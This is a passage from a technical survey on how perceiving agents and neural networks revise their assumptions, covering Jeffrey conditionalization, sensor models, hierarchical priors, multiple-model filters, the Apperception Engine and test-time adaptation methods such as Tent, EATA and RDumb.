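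Two restrictions keep the agent's reasoning manageable. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one mistaken percept could let the agent infer anything. Ismail and Kasrin use relevance logic, which allows a conclusion only if the premises contribute to it. The agent also reasons only from a "focus set" of beliefs connected to the percept or its current activity, plus a few vital ones, such as that it should leave a burning building. Engineers can adjust the size of this set to the available computing power.

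The method lets an agent revise an assumption about perception, but it depends on a ranking that engineers have to supply. If the agent ranked its assumptions about colour above all its memories, it would change the memories instead. The agent can keep or drop the conclusion that the mug is red, but the framework has no rule for believing it less strongly. Learning that the lamp is red causes a revision only if the agent also believes that red light is abnormal, because "the lamp is red" and "the mug is red" don't contradict each other. The paper defines the framework but does not test it on a robot.

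### Why Jeffrey's rule ignores the red lamp

Probabilities would seem a natural way to handle a percept that is only partly trustworthy. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves the agent uncertain, such as a glimpse of a tablecloth in poor light. The glimpse might make the agent 60% sure that the cloth is green and 40% sure that it is blue. Jeffrey's rule then calculates the new probability of any other statement A:

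new p(A) = Σ old p(A | B) × new p(B)

where the sum runs over the possibilities B whose probabilities the glimpse changed directly, here "green" and "blue".

*Commutativity or Holism?* (Weisberg, 2009) argued that this rule has trouble with undercutting defeaters. Suppose that before looking at the mug, the robot gives "red" a probability of 50% and "tinted light" 10%, and considers the two unrelated. Looking at the mug raises the probability of "red" to 95%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the probability of "tinted light" remains 0.1, and the probability of "red and tinted light" becomes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. If the robot then discovers that the light was tinted, the probability of "red" is 0.095 / 0.1, so it stays at 95%.

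This happens because the rule changes the probabilities of "red" and "not red" but preserves the proportions within each. Before the robot looked, the chance of tinted light was one in ten whether or not the mug was red. The same is true afterwards, so learning that the light is tinted would not change the robot's belief about the mug's colour. It should change that belief, because the belief now depends on how the mug looked.

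Weisberg's critics generally respond that he applied the rule to the wrong set of possibilities. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that the rule requires those proportions to stay the same, and that they don't in Weisberg's cases. According to Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, Jeffrey himself saw this requirement as a condition for using the rule. Miller proposes letting the look change the probabilities of four possibilities, each combining a colour of the mug with a state of the light.

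| Possibility | Before the look | After, changing only "red" and "not red" | After, changing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tinted light | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
| Not red, tinted light | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Red, ordinary light | 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.88 |
| Not red, ordinary light | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| **Red, once the robot knows the light was tinted** | **50%** | **95%** | **70%** |

In the last two columns, looking at the mug makes the robot 95% sure that it is red. Learning about the light reduces this to 70% only in the last column.

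Weisberg had anticipated this response, and Miller discusses his objection. To get the four numbers, someone has to combine the percept with knowledge of how light affects colour, which is what an updating rule was supposed to do. Miller answers that no rule of this kind can turn an experience into probabilities, so his proposal is no worse off than the simpler version. This answer defends the consistency of Jeffrey's rule, but an engineer would still need a way to get the numbers. The list of possibilities also doubles with every condition added, so ten conditions and the mug's colour make 2,048 possibilities.

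Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem, and Lange (2024), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization Permits Undermining*, also rejects Weisberg's argument. Gallow accepts it and proposes a new updating rule. For an engineer, which rule is to blame matters less than the table's result that the light has an effect only if the program considers it when processing the percept.

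### A sensor model that includes the light

In *Imaginary Foundations*, Schwarz (2018) asks how to design a robot that searches for mushrooms or landmines. If each sensor signal always set the same probabilities for the states of the world, a new signal would erase what the robot had learned. The robot also couldn't learn that a signal usually has a different cause in its present surroundings than elsewhere. Schwarz recommends instead giving the robot a sensor model, so that it can apply Bayes' rule to the signal itself, and letting experience change that model.

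For the mug, suppose that in ordinary light 98% of red objects and 2% of others look red. In tinted light, all red objects and 43% of others look red. With the same starting probabilities as before, a red-looking mug has a 94% probability of being red, which falls to 70% if the robot learns that the light is tinted. The robot calculates both figures from its sensor model, so nobody has to supply them separately.

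The sensor model can also help the robot detect tinted light. More objects look red when the light is tinted, so one red-looking mug raises the probability of tinted light from 10% to 14%. If ten different objects in a row look red, the probability rises to about 80%, assuming their colours are unrelated. OSCAR's rules respond to information that the light is red, but they do not make a run of red-looking objects a reason to suspect it.

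The example also shows a weakness in OSCAR's failure rates. Things that look red in the tinted light are red 70% of the time only because half of the objects are red. In a room where only a tenth are red, the same camera in the same light would be right 21% of the time when an object looked red. A robot that still used the 70% figure in the second room would greatly overestimate how often objects that look red are red. With Schwarz's method, it would only need to change its prior probability that an object is red.

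But the model must be detailed enough for the agent to recognise repeated evidence. Schwarz points out that a second glimpse of the tablecloth from the same position should hardly change the agent's beliefs, because it adds little to the first. A robot that treated every frame from a stationary camera as independent would soon become far too confident. Schwarz sets aside the amount of computation required, which is a serious obstacle for a camera with millions of pixels.

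### What the program has to be given

An explicit rule about tinted light is useless to a program that cannot represent the light. Engineers can partly get around this by adding a placeholder for anything they haven't listed. Eppe and Bhatt did this for a robotic wheelchair in a smart home, in *Narrative based Postdictive Reasoning for Cognitive Robotics*. Their software assumes that opening a door will work unless there is an "abnormality". If a sensor reports that the door is still closed, the software infers an abnormality and makes a new plan, which can include asking maintenance staff to fix the problem.

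The placeholder lets the wheelchair respond to a fault that nobody described in advance. But the software takes the sensor's report as true and attributes the failure to the attempt to open the door. If the door had opened and the sensor was broken, the wheelchair would look for another route unnecessarily. It would help to include the sensor among the things that can be abnormal, but the program would then need a way to decide whether the sensor or the attempt to open the door was at fault.

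To apply such a rule, an agent must also know that the rule's condition holds. In the test run, Pollock told OSCAR about the red light. A robot would have to learn this from another sensor or from a person. OSCAR's definition of perception includes information from a human operator, so either report would also be defeasible, and the agent may need further rules about when to doubt it.

Engineers also have to estimate the failure rate, and a small sample leaves it uncertain. Suppose they check ten objects that look red under tinted light and find that seven are red. The true share of such objects that are red could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the discounted strength could be anything from zero to 0.86. If 700 out of 1,000 are red, the share narrows to between 67% and 73%, and the strength to between 0.34 and 0.46. For driving software in fog, engineers might measure how often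 the road is empty when the cameras show it as empty. That would take many foggy drives and another way of knowing what was on the road.

An agent that relied only on its own percepts might be unable to measure its failure rate. Pollock came to doubt his standard example, the rule that looking red is a reason to believe something is red, partly because of his own cataract surgery. In Pollock and Oved's *Vision, Knowledge, And The Mystery Link*, he describes how everything looked blue through the eye with the new lens. The natural lens yellows with age, so red things slowly come to look different over a lifetime without the person noticing. If a built-in rule linked "red" to one fixed appearance, it would go wrong as the lens aged. The person couldn't discover the error, because everything else they knew about red things would come from objects that the same rule had identified as red.

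Pollock and Oved kept the general principle that percepts justify beliefs, but reinterpreted what it means for something to look red. Engineers can take a more practical approach and show a robot's camera a card whose colours they have measured with a different instrument.

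## Learning new priors, sensor models and categories

Engineers can use the card with measured colours to correct a robot's camera. With a touch sensor, the bump-and-dent system can make a similar correction itself in the room with the floor lamp. Looking alone could not change the 0.95 probability it gave to light from above.

### One light for the whole room

Suppose the system assumes that all the patches in a room are lit from the same unknown direction, and that its touch sensor is right 90% of the time. A patch that is bright at the top is a dent if the light comes from below and a bump if it comes from above, so the sensor reports "dent" with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Each "dent" report for such a patch therefore multiplies the odds of light from below by 9.

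| Bright-topped patches that felt like dents | Odds of light from below | Probability of light from below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 9 to 19 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 0.97 |

The system touches a different patch each time. After the third touch, it gives the next bright-topped patch a 97% chance of being a dent before touching it. The sensor will sometimes report a bump by mistake, and each such error divides the odds of light from below by 9. Even so, after ten touches in this room, the system would favour light from below more than 99% of the time.

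This is an example of hierarchical inference. The prior for each patch depends on a quantity one level up, the light in the room, which the system estimates at the same time. Engineers can add another level for the share of all rooms that are lit from below. Suppose the system's starting estimate of that share carries the weight of 20 rooms, one of them lit from below. If it then visits ten rooms and finds that six are lit from below, its prior for the next room is

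(1 + 6) / (20 + 10) = 0.23

A single "dent" report in that room raises the probability to 0.73, compared with 0.32 under the original prior. If the starting estimate had carried the weight of 200 rooms, ten of them lit from below, the same experience would have raised the prior only from 0.05 to 0.08.

The system cannot revise its assumption if it gives light from above a probability of exactly 1, because light from below then has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. A tiny probability is much less of an obstacle. If the system began with a one-in-a-million chance of light from below, seven "dent" reports in a row would make it the more likely explanation.

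A system that is certain that light comes from above has to treat every "dent" report from a bright-topped patch as a sensor error. If it were also estimating the sensor's reliability, it would conclude that a 90% accurate sensor is only 10% accurate. The system would then keep its false prior and also have a false sensor model.

The calculation also fails if the system assumes that each patch has its own light. Touching a patch then raises the probability of light from below to 0.32 for that patch, but the next one starts at 0.05 again. After a thousand touches, the system would still give the next bright-topped patch a 0.95 probability of being a bump. To learn about the room, it has to assume that the patches share a light, which can also be false. In a hall with a floor lamp at one end and ceiling lights at the other, the system would wrongly apply what it learned near the lamp to patches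 under the ceiling lights.

### How people relearn the direction of light

The 2004 experiment by Adams, Graf and Ernst put people in a similar position. According to Seriès and Seitz (2013), in *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, participants first judged by eye whether shaded shapes bulged outwards or inwards, and the experimenters inferred from their answers where they assumed the light was. During training, participants could also touch the shapes. What they felt matched a light 30 degrees away from the one they had assumed, so some shapes that looked like bumps felt like dents. When they judged by eye alone again, their assumed light direction had shifted significantly towards the trained one.

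The shift was probably much smaller than 30 degrees. In *Re-learning the light source prior*, a 2004 conference abstract on the same kind of training, Adams, Graf and Ernst called the new direction "slightly shifted". *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts* later reported that, after a few hours of training, people assumed that red light came from roughly overhead and green light from a direction shifted by 10 degrees.

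Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, reports that the training also affected a task people had not been trained on, changing which of two sides of an object they judged to be lighter. This is evidence that they had learned something about the light and had not just memorised answers about bumps.

Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, investigated what makes the training work. They divided 32 people into three groups. The first group viewed the shapes with one eye and felt them through a force-feedback device. The second group also felt the shapes but used both eyes during training, so they could see the true depth from the start of each trial. The third group touched nothing and saw the true depth only at the moments when a person in the first group would have been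 touching a shape.

The first and third groups learned about equally well. The second group learned much less, although it had the most information. Adams and colleagues concluded that people change this assumption most readily when they first see a shape wrongly and then have to reinterpret it, which they called the "oops" factor. The second group rarely made the initial mistake.

Bayes' rule does not predict this result. In the table above, three "dent" reports have the same effect whether or not the system has already guessed "bump". But Adams and colleagues found that a simple Bayesian model with an adjustable light direction fitted each person's answers well, so the rule may be a better description of how people use their assumption about light direction than of how they learn it.

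Most participants from the first two groups who trained for two days still showed a shift in tests over the following week, although they had presumably spent that week under overhead light. This may be because they learned a separate light direction for the laboratory, as people in the later experiment did for green light. A system that did this would keep its ordinary prior, but it would need to recognise which context it was in.

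Other results suggest that people don't store the assumption as one number that every visual process uses. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, touch training changed people's shape judgments, but not the light direction they assumed when searching for an odd shape among others. *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* found that touch strongly affected how people saw textured surfaces, but only temporarily and near where they touched. It concluded that their prior had probably not changed.

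Skog, Meese and colleagues (2024), in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, tested six surveyors from Britain's mapping agency, who spend years studying aerial photographs with north at the top. Because the British sun shines mostly from the south, these photographs are lit from the bottom of the page. In 10,000 trials with noisy pictures of hedges and ditches, the surveyors were less inclined than six novices to assume that light came from above. This is consistent with learning at work, but the groups were small, and nobody had tested the surveyors before they took the job.

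People also revise an assumption that resembles the stationary tracker's. They tend to expect objects to be still or slow, which makes them misjudge the direction of faint moving lines. Seriès and Seitz describe an experiment in which two groups watched such lines in five daily sessions without feedback. The lines moved twice as fast for one group as for the other. The group that saw slow lines did not change. The other group's error shrank and, after three days, reversed, as if they now expected things to move fast, so the training had replaced one bias with another.

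### Learning how noisy the sensor is

An agent may also need to learn its sensor model. Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, point out that most studies of how people combine priors with sensory evidence assume that people already know how reliable that evidence is. But its reliability changes over time, so people have to keep learning it too.

In 1970, the control engineer Raman Mehra published a method that lets a tracking filter learn how noisy its sensor is and how unpredictably the object moves. The method uses the order of the filter's innovations, which are the differences between its readings and its predictions, because the size of an innovation does not distinguish noise from unpredictable motion. If noise makes a reading 3 metres too high, the next one will probably be lower, so a positive innovation tends to be followed by a negative one. If the object really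 moved 3 metres, it stays there, and the next innovation is as likely to be positive as negative.

The arithmetic is simplest for a filter that expects each reading to equal the last one. Let R be the variance of the sensor noise and Q the variance of the object's random movement between readings. Then

variance of the innovations = Q + 2R

average product of consecutive innovations = −R

The filter measures both left-hand sides from its own record and solves for Q and R. It can then calculate how far to move its estimate towards each new reading. The table shows two cases in which the innovations are equally large on average.

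| Variance of the innovations | Average product of consecutive innovations | Sensor noise, R | Movement, Q | How far to move towards a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 83% of the way |
| 6 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 46% of the way |

A filter needs a lot of data to estimate R well. In the first case, 100 readings give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.6, more than half the true value. With 1,000 readings, the error falls to about 0.2, but if rain made the sensor noisier halfway through, the filter would average over both conditions.

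Adjusting the noise levels can help even when the underlying model is wrong. Suppose the earlier tracker, which assumed its drifting target was stationary, instead allowed for random movement with a variance of 0.03 per second. This assumption is also false, because the target moves steadily, but the estimate would settle about half a metre behind the target instead of continuing to fall further back. The filter would report an error of 0.4 metres when it was typically 0.6 metres off, which is slightly overconfident but much more useful.

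### Weighing several motion models

Steady drift requires a different model, not just a different noise level. Engineers can run several filters at once, each with its own assumption about how the object moves, and use the readings to weight them. The standard version is the interacting multiple model filter, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published in 1988.

The table below shows one update by each of two filters tracking a car that has been parked at 0 metres. One filter assumes that the car stays parked, and the other assumes that it is driving off. The new reading is 2 metres.

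| Step | Parked | Driving off |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the reading | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Allow a 2% chance that the car has switched | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| Predict the reading, with its standard deviation | 0 m (1 m) | 2.5 m (1.5 m) |
| Find the probability density of a 2 m reading | 0.054 | 0.252 |
| Multiply by the probability and rescale | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Update each filter's position estimate | About 0 m | 2.2 m |

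Before predicting, each filter blends both filters' previous estimates, weighted by how likely the car is to have switched. This keeps the "driving off" filter's estimate close to the car's actual position while the car is parked. If the next reading is about 4.5 metres, the probability that the car is driving off rises above 99%.

Without the 2% chance of switching, a long series of readings from a parked car could push the probability of "driving off" so low that the computer rounded it to zero, where it would stay.

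The program usually outputs a single position by averaging the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, which here gives about 0.6 metres. This keeps the typical error small, but the average matches neither filter's estimate, so a vehicle that has to drive past would do better to plan for both possibilities.

Such a filter can only choose among the models in its list or average over them. The software in Uber's Tempe car did not include crossing mid-block among a pedestrian's possible goals, so even with one filter for each goal in the software, the car would not have assigned that goal to a pedestrian.

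### Adding a category

Some programs can add new categories to the list themselves. A common method uses a statistical rule called a Dirichlet process. After the program has sorted n objects into categories, the prior probability that the next object belongs to a category with m members is m / (n + α), and the probability that it needs a new category is α / (n + α). The engineer chooses α, which sets how readily the program adds categories.

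Suppose the roadside system that could represent only cars and bicycles has seen 99 of them, in nearly equal numbers, and α is 1, so the prior probability of a new category is 1%. If the system makes no assumption about how often the unknown object looks narrow, lidar sweeps of a pedestrian raise that probability exactly as they did for the hypothesis "something else". But this program keeps the new category and learns what its members look like. After it has placed ten pedestrians there, with 100 sweeps of each, 40 sweeps of the next one give the category a probability of about 82%, compared with 9% for the first pedestrian.

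The program has learned that a third kind of object exists, but it still describes every object by how often its outline looks narrow. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, raises this objection to Dirichlet processes in general. He argues that they can add new states within a representation but can't switch from describing the world as coloured pixels to describing it as objects with positions, unless someone has already built in a way to represent objects.

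### Inventing hidden objects and properties

The Apperception Engine goes further by positing things its sensors never detect. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of sensory input*, designed it to search for a small program that would produce a given sequence of sensor readings.

A sensor might report that a lamp is on, off, off, on, off, off, with the pattern repeating. The engine's rules are deterministic, so what is true at one moment fixes what is true at the next. If "off" always led to "on", the third reading would have been "on", and if it always led to "off", the fourth would have been "off". No rule about "on" and "off" alone can explain the sequence. The engine could invent a hidden property that cycles through three values, and add a rule that the lamp is on only during the first. The sensor doesn't detect this property, but the theory that includes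 it explains every reading and predicts the next one.

A theory has four parts: the types of things that exist, the initial facts, the rules for how facts change, and constraints, such as that a lamp is either on or off but not both. A fact stays true until a new one contradicts it. The engine also requires that a chain of relations connect all the objects, that constraints link all the properties, that the facts at each moment satisfy those constraints, and that rules connect each moment to the next. The rules cannot name individual objects, so the engine can't explain a reading that doesn't fit by making an exception for one lamp.

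*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the engine on five kinds of problem: simple grid patterns that evolve by fixed rules, rhythms and nursery tunes, letter sequences from intelligence tests, tasks that combine different senses, and tasks in which objects pass out of sight. The engine had to predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones. It did much better than the neural networks used for comparison, and it matched human performance on the letter sequences. Removing any one of the four requirements for a coherent theory noticeably reduced its accuracy.

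These problems were tiny, with less than 300 bits of information in each sequence, compared with 24,576 bits for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Evans and colleagues also supplied some knowledge by hand, such as the order of the letters in the alphabet.

The engine's input is a greater limitation for perception. It receives ready-made statements such as "the lamp is on", not voltages or pixels, so something else has to turn the sensor signal into those statements, and that step contains many of the assumptions discussed so far. If a camera program in the room with the floor lamp reported dents as bumps, the engine would treat the bumps as facts and search for a theory to explain them. In later work, Evans and others combined the engine with a small neural network so that the system could learn to interpret raw images and find the rules at the same time.

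### Testing a new way of describing the world

An agent that invents categories can also invent useless ones, so it needs a way to reject them. Testing an ordinary belief is fairly simple. A robot that believes there is a cup on the table can reach for the cup. But Windridge asks how a robot that changes the categories it uses to describe the table could find out that the change was a mistake, or even whether the objects it recognises now are the ones it recognised before.

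His answer is that the agent should keep its old categories and build new ones on top of them. Suppose a robot's idea of an object includes the rule that two objects can't be in the same place. While trying things at random, it drops a ball into a bowl and finds an exception. It might then form the category "container". It can test whether an object is a container by trying to put something inside it. It can test the category itself by checking whether dividing objects into containers and non-containers shortens its description of what it can do in the world. If there were only one container in the world, or if the robot couldn't learn to recognise containers by sight, it would do better to drop the category.

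Windridge uses the same test for the step from pixels to objects. A picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. If the picture always shows two distinct objects, each at any of the 100 positions, about 10,000 descriptions cover every case. The agent could discover this more compact description by noticing that some groups of pixels stay together when it moves them.

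According to Windridge, the agent must take its own motor commands for granted. It can doubt where it is and what is around it, but not that it has just issued the command "turn left". If someone swapped a robot's left and right controls, the robot could build a mirror image of the real map, and every turn would have the result that this map predicted. The robot could not tell swapped controls from a mirror-image world by moving and looking. A gyroscope could reveal the swap, but only if the robot took the gyroscope's left and right for granted.

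Windridge and Thill (2018), in *Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition*, develop this into the claim that only an agent with a body, whose perceptions are linked to its actions from the start, can revise its representations as freely as people do. The Apperception Engine seems to be only a partial counterexample. It invents objects without acting on anything, and Evans and colleagues test its theories by prediction alone, but its programming language already includes objects that persist over time, so it did not have to discover the idea of an object. Neither side has shown whether a passive system could get from raw pixels to objects without built-in help. Windridge's case rests on argument, and his 2015 paper reports no experiment comparing agents with and without bodies.

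### What stays fixed

Every method described here leaves something fixed. The multiple-model filter cannot revise its list of models or its 2% chance of switching, and the Apperception Engine cannot revise its programming language. Engineers could let the filter estimate the chance of switching, but they would then have to choose a prior for that estimate. Colombo describes a similar situation in the debate about human minds, where nativists and empiricists agree that people are born with some structure that makes learning possible but disagree about how much there is and how specialised it is.

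The fixed parts also make it possible to learn from little data. The Apperception Engine can find a theory from fewer than 300 bits of data because its language and its requirements for a coherent theory exclude most alternatives.

How much harm a false assumption does at the fixed level depends on whether data can outweigh it. Suppose one system starts as if it had already seen 20 rooms, one of them lit from below, and another starts as if it had seen two rooms, one of them lit from below. If both then visit 100 rooms and find 60 lit from below, the first estimates the share at 51% and the second at 60%. After 10,000 rooms in the same proportion, both estimates are 60% to the nearest percent, so the starting numbers hardly matter. But a system built to assume a separate light for each patch would be as wrong about the next patch after 10,000 rooms as it was in the first room.

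## Updating a neural network while it is in use

The bump-and-dent system needed a touch sensor to learn where the light was, but a network that labels photographs usually has no second sensor. The images it receives during use also have no labels, so it gets no feedback on which of its answers were wrong. Test-time adaptation still changes the network, using only the new images and the network's own outputs.

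### Two steps without labels

The first step concerns the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes the values from one channel, roughly a detector for one visual feature, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

In the most common design, batch normalisation, a finished network uses the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) calculated from its training images. Test-time adaptation recalculates them from the current batch, the group of images the network processes together.

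In an invented example, a channel responds to wheels. On clear training images, its value is 14 when there is a wheel and 6 when there isn't. Half of these images contain a wheel, so μ is 10 and σ is 4. The table shows (x − μ) / σ for three batches.

| Batch | Channel values | With the training statistics | With the batch's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, half with wheels | 14 and 6 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
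| Foggy, half with wheels | 17 and 15 | +1.75 and +1.25 | +1 and −1 |
| Clear, all with wheels | 14 | +1 | 0 |

Fog raises both values and brings them closer together, so with the training statistics every foggy image seems to contain a wheel. Using the batch's own statistics corrects this, but on the last batch it also removes the evidence for wheels, because recalculating the statistics works only if the batch contains the usual mixture of things.

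The second step changes γ and β to make the network's predictions more certain. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured uncertainty by the entropy of a prediction:

H = −Σ p(class k) × log p(class k)

A prediction of 0.6 for "car" and 0.4 for "bicycle" has an entropy of 0.67 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Changing it to 0.9 and 0.1 cuts the entropy to 0.33. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the entropy falls by the same amount whether the object is a car or a bicycle.

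Tent lowers the entropy of the network's predictions because Wang and colleagues found that, on corrupted pictures, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often. The network can always reduce a single prediction's entropy to zero by assigning all the probability to the class that is already most likely, which corrects nothing. Tent therefore averages the entropy over the batch and changes only γ and β, which all the images share and which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. It outputs its answers for each batch before making a small change to γ and β that would have lowered the average entropy, so each update affects only later batches.

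A simplified example shows how sharing parameters can help or hurt. Suppose a network assigns three images probabilities of 88%, 73% and 40% for "car", and the remaining probability to "bicycle". One shared shift towards "car" could raise these to 95%, 88% and 65%, reducing the average entropy from 0.54 to 0.40 nats. The update uses the other two images to correct a mistake if the third shows a car obscured by fog, but introduces a mistake if it shows a bicycle. Larger shifts reduce the entropy further, towards zero, as the probability of "car" approaches 100% for every image.

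### Gains on corrupted photographs

Researchers usually test these methods on photographs with added noise, blur, artificial weather or compression. Wang and colleagues reduced the error from 40.8% to 14.3% on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Recalculating the statistics alone reduced it to 17.3%, so the entropy step contributed only three of the 26.5 percentage points. The entropy step contributed more on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, lowering the error from 49.9% with recalculated statistics alone to 44.0%.

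Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, broke the CIFAR-10-C result down into 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, and using new statistics alone raised it by 12.2. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56% to 81%. But each method they tested did worse than the unchanged network on six or seven of the 75 combinations, mostly mild fog, blur and changes in brightness or contrast. The unchanged network was already at least 90% accurate on these, so there was little to correct. Gains were much smaller for weather (about 5 points) than for noise (26 to 28 points).

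The severity of a shift can also determine which kind of method works. For detecting objects in bad weather, *CD-Buffer* (2026) reports that adding components to the network works well under moderate shifts but poorly under severe ones, and that the opposite is true of suppressing parts of the network.

The entropy step can increase a network's error when most of its initial answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its error was 71.3% before Tent was applied and 79.8% after.

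### Small, uneven and hostile batches

A camera on a motorway may deliver hundreds of frames in a row that contain little except cars, like the batch of wheels in the table. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) measured the effect on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of everyday objects. A standard network with batch normalisation was 36.2% accurate without adaptation. With Tent, accuracy fell to 6.6% when the classes arrived unevenly, and to 0.6% when images arrived one at a time. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) also found that methods relying on batch statistics collapse when each batch contains too few images.

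Some networks calculate their normalisation statistics within each image, which largely avoids this problem. In the ImageNet-R test, Tent slightly improved the accuracy of one such network, from 40.8% to 42.2%, even with one image at a time. The newest method in *Adapt in the Wild* raised the accuracy of another such network, a vision transformer, from 43.1% to 62.8%, also with one image at a time. For a single camera, the choice of network can therefore matter more than the choice of adaptation rule.

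Sharing a batch also creates a security problem, because one person's images can affect how the network classifies another's. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), attackers who controlled 5% of a batch could make the network give a wrong answer of their choice for someone else's unaltered image in over 92% of attempts on ImageNet-C. A cloud service that mixes images from many users is more exposed to this attack than a car that processes only its own images.

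### Collapse over long runs

Repeated updates can push a network towards giving the same answer with certainty for every image, as in the three-image example. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test long enough to show this, with 7.5 million images per run. One corruption fades out as another fades in, such as fog turning to rain, and the difficulty stays roughly constant throughout a run. The table gives one network's average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

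| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. EATA learns only from selected images and penalises changes to the original weights. RDumb uses EATA's selection without the penalty and restores the original network after every 1,000 batches. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods on all the benchmarks that Press and colleagues used.

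Resetting works because adaptation is fast and decay is slow. In these tests, a network using EATA's selection rule reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 batches, so it recovers soon after a reset. Recalculating the statistics without changing any weights never caused collapse in the tests, because the statistics are calculated afresh for each batch.

Later methods reset less often or less completely. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the network's outputs over each batch and measure how strongly the result concentrates on a few classes. If the concentration rises above its running average, the program resets the layers nearest the output, and it resets more layers when the rise is larger. Adding this to ROID, a method that blends the adapted weights with the original ones, raised accuracy on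 the hard version of the long test from 12.5% to 22.2%. ROID with fixed resets reached 15.4%.

That is a large relative gain, but the network was still wrong nearly four times in five. Lim and colleagues also chose their settings using a small part of the hard test, the one on which their method gained most. On ImageNet-D109, where the pictures differ in style, all three versions were between 46.0% and 46.5% accurate, compared with 32.5% for the unadapted network. Adaptation clearly helped, but the way the program reset the network made little difference.

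Another drawback of fixed resets is that accuracy drops sharply just after each one, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). This could be dangerous if a car needed its cameras at that moment. The same paper reports long-run decline on pictures in different artistic styles, so collapse is not limited to artificial noise.

Short tests can miss collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha found none in a stream of 256 batches, but the runs in *RDumb* lasted more than 100,000. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) notes that most evaluations still cover at most tens of changes in conditions, whereas a system used for years might encounter thousands.

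### Selecting images and anchoring weights

EATA learns from an image only if the entropy of its prediction is below a threshold. With 1,000 classes, the usual threshold is 2.8 nats, and the maximum possible entropy is 6.9. EATA also skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, so that a run of similar frames doesn't dominate the updates. SAR also selects images, and it looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the entropy much, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). An image that the network classifies confidently but wrongly can still pass an entropy threshold.

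Selecting images can also switch adaptation off without anyone noticing. In the study by Guha Majumdar and Saha, EATA's accuracy differed from that of new statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points, probably because their version skipped any image whose prediction had a similarity above 0.05 to the average of earlier predictions. Press and colleagues used that threshold with 1,000 classes, where a fully certain prediction has a similarity of about 0.03 and passes. With ten equally common classes, the similarity is about 1/√10, or 0.32, even for a fully certain prediction, so the filter would reject almost every image after the first batch. The result shows the risk of copying settings between tasks more than it counts against selecting images.

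Anchoring the weights to their original values slows adaptation somewhat. On a shorter benchmark, EATA was 41.8% accurate with its anchoring penalty and 43.8% without it. But on the medium version of the long test, it was 35.4% accurate with the penalty, and its accuracy fell to 1.1% without it.

Another safeguard compares the leading candidate answers before choosing one. *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026) analyzes such a method and reports that it replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 2.4 to 4.5% of cases. Most of these errors occurred when the leading candidates were nearly tied, so a rule that kept the first answer in near-ties might avoid many of them.

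### Adapting only when something has changed

Adaptation does most harm when there is little to correct, so a program could first test whether conditions have changed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) describes a method called POEM that does this with imaginary bets. POEM records the entropies of the network's predictions on spare images from the original conditions. For each new image, it calculates u, the share of the recorded entropies that are no larger than the entropy of the network's prediction for that image. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

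The program then multiplies its imaginary money by

1 + ε × (u − 0.5)

where it sets the size of the bet, ε, before the image arrives. Without a shift, no choice of bets can make the money grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 times the starting sum is at most 1%. If the new images are harder and u stays at 0.8, a program that sets ε to 1 gains 30% per image and has about 190 times its starting sum after 20 images.

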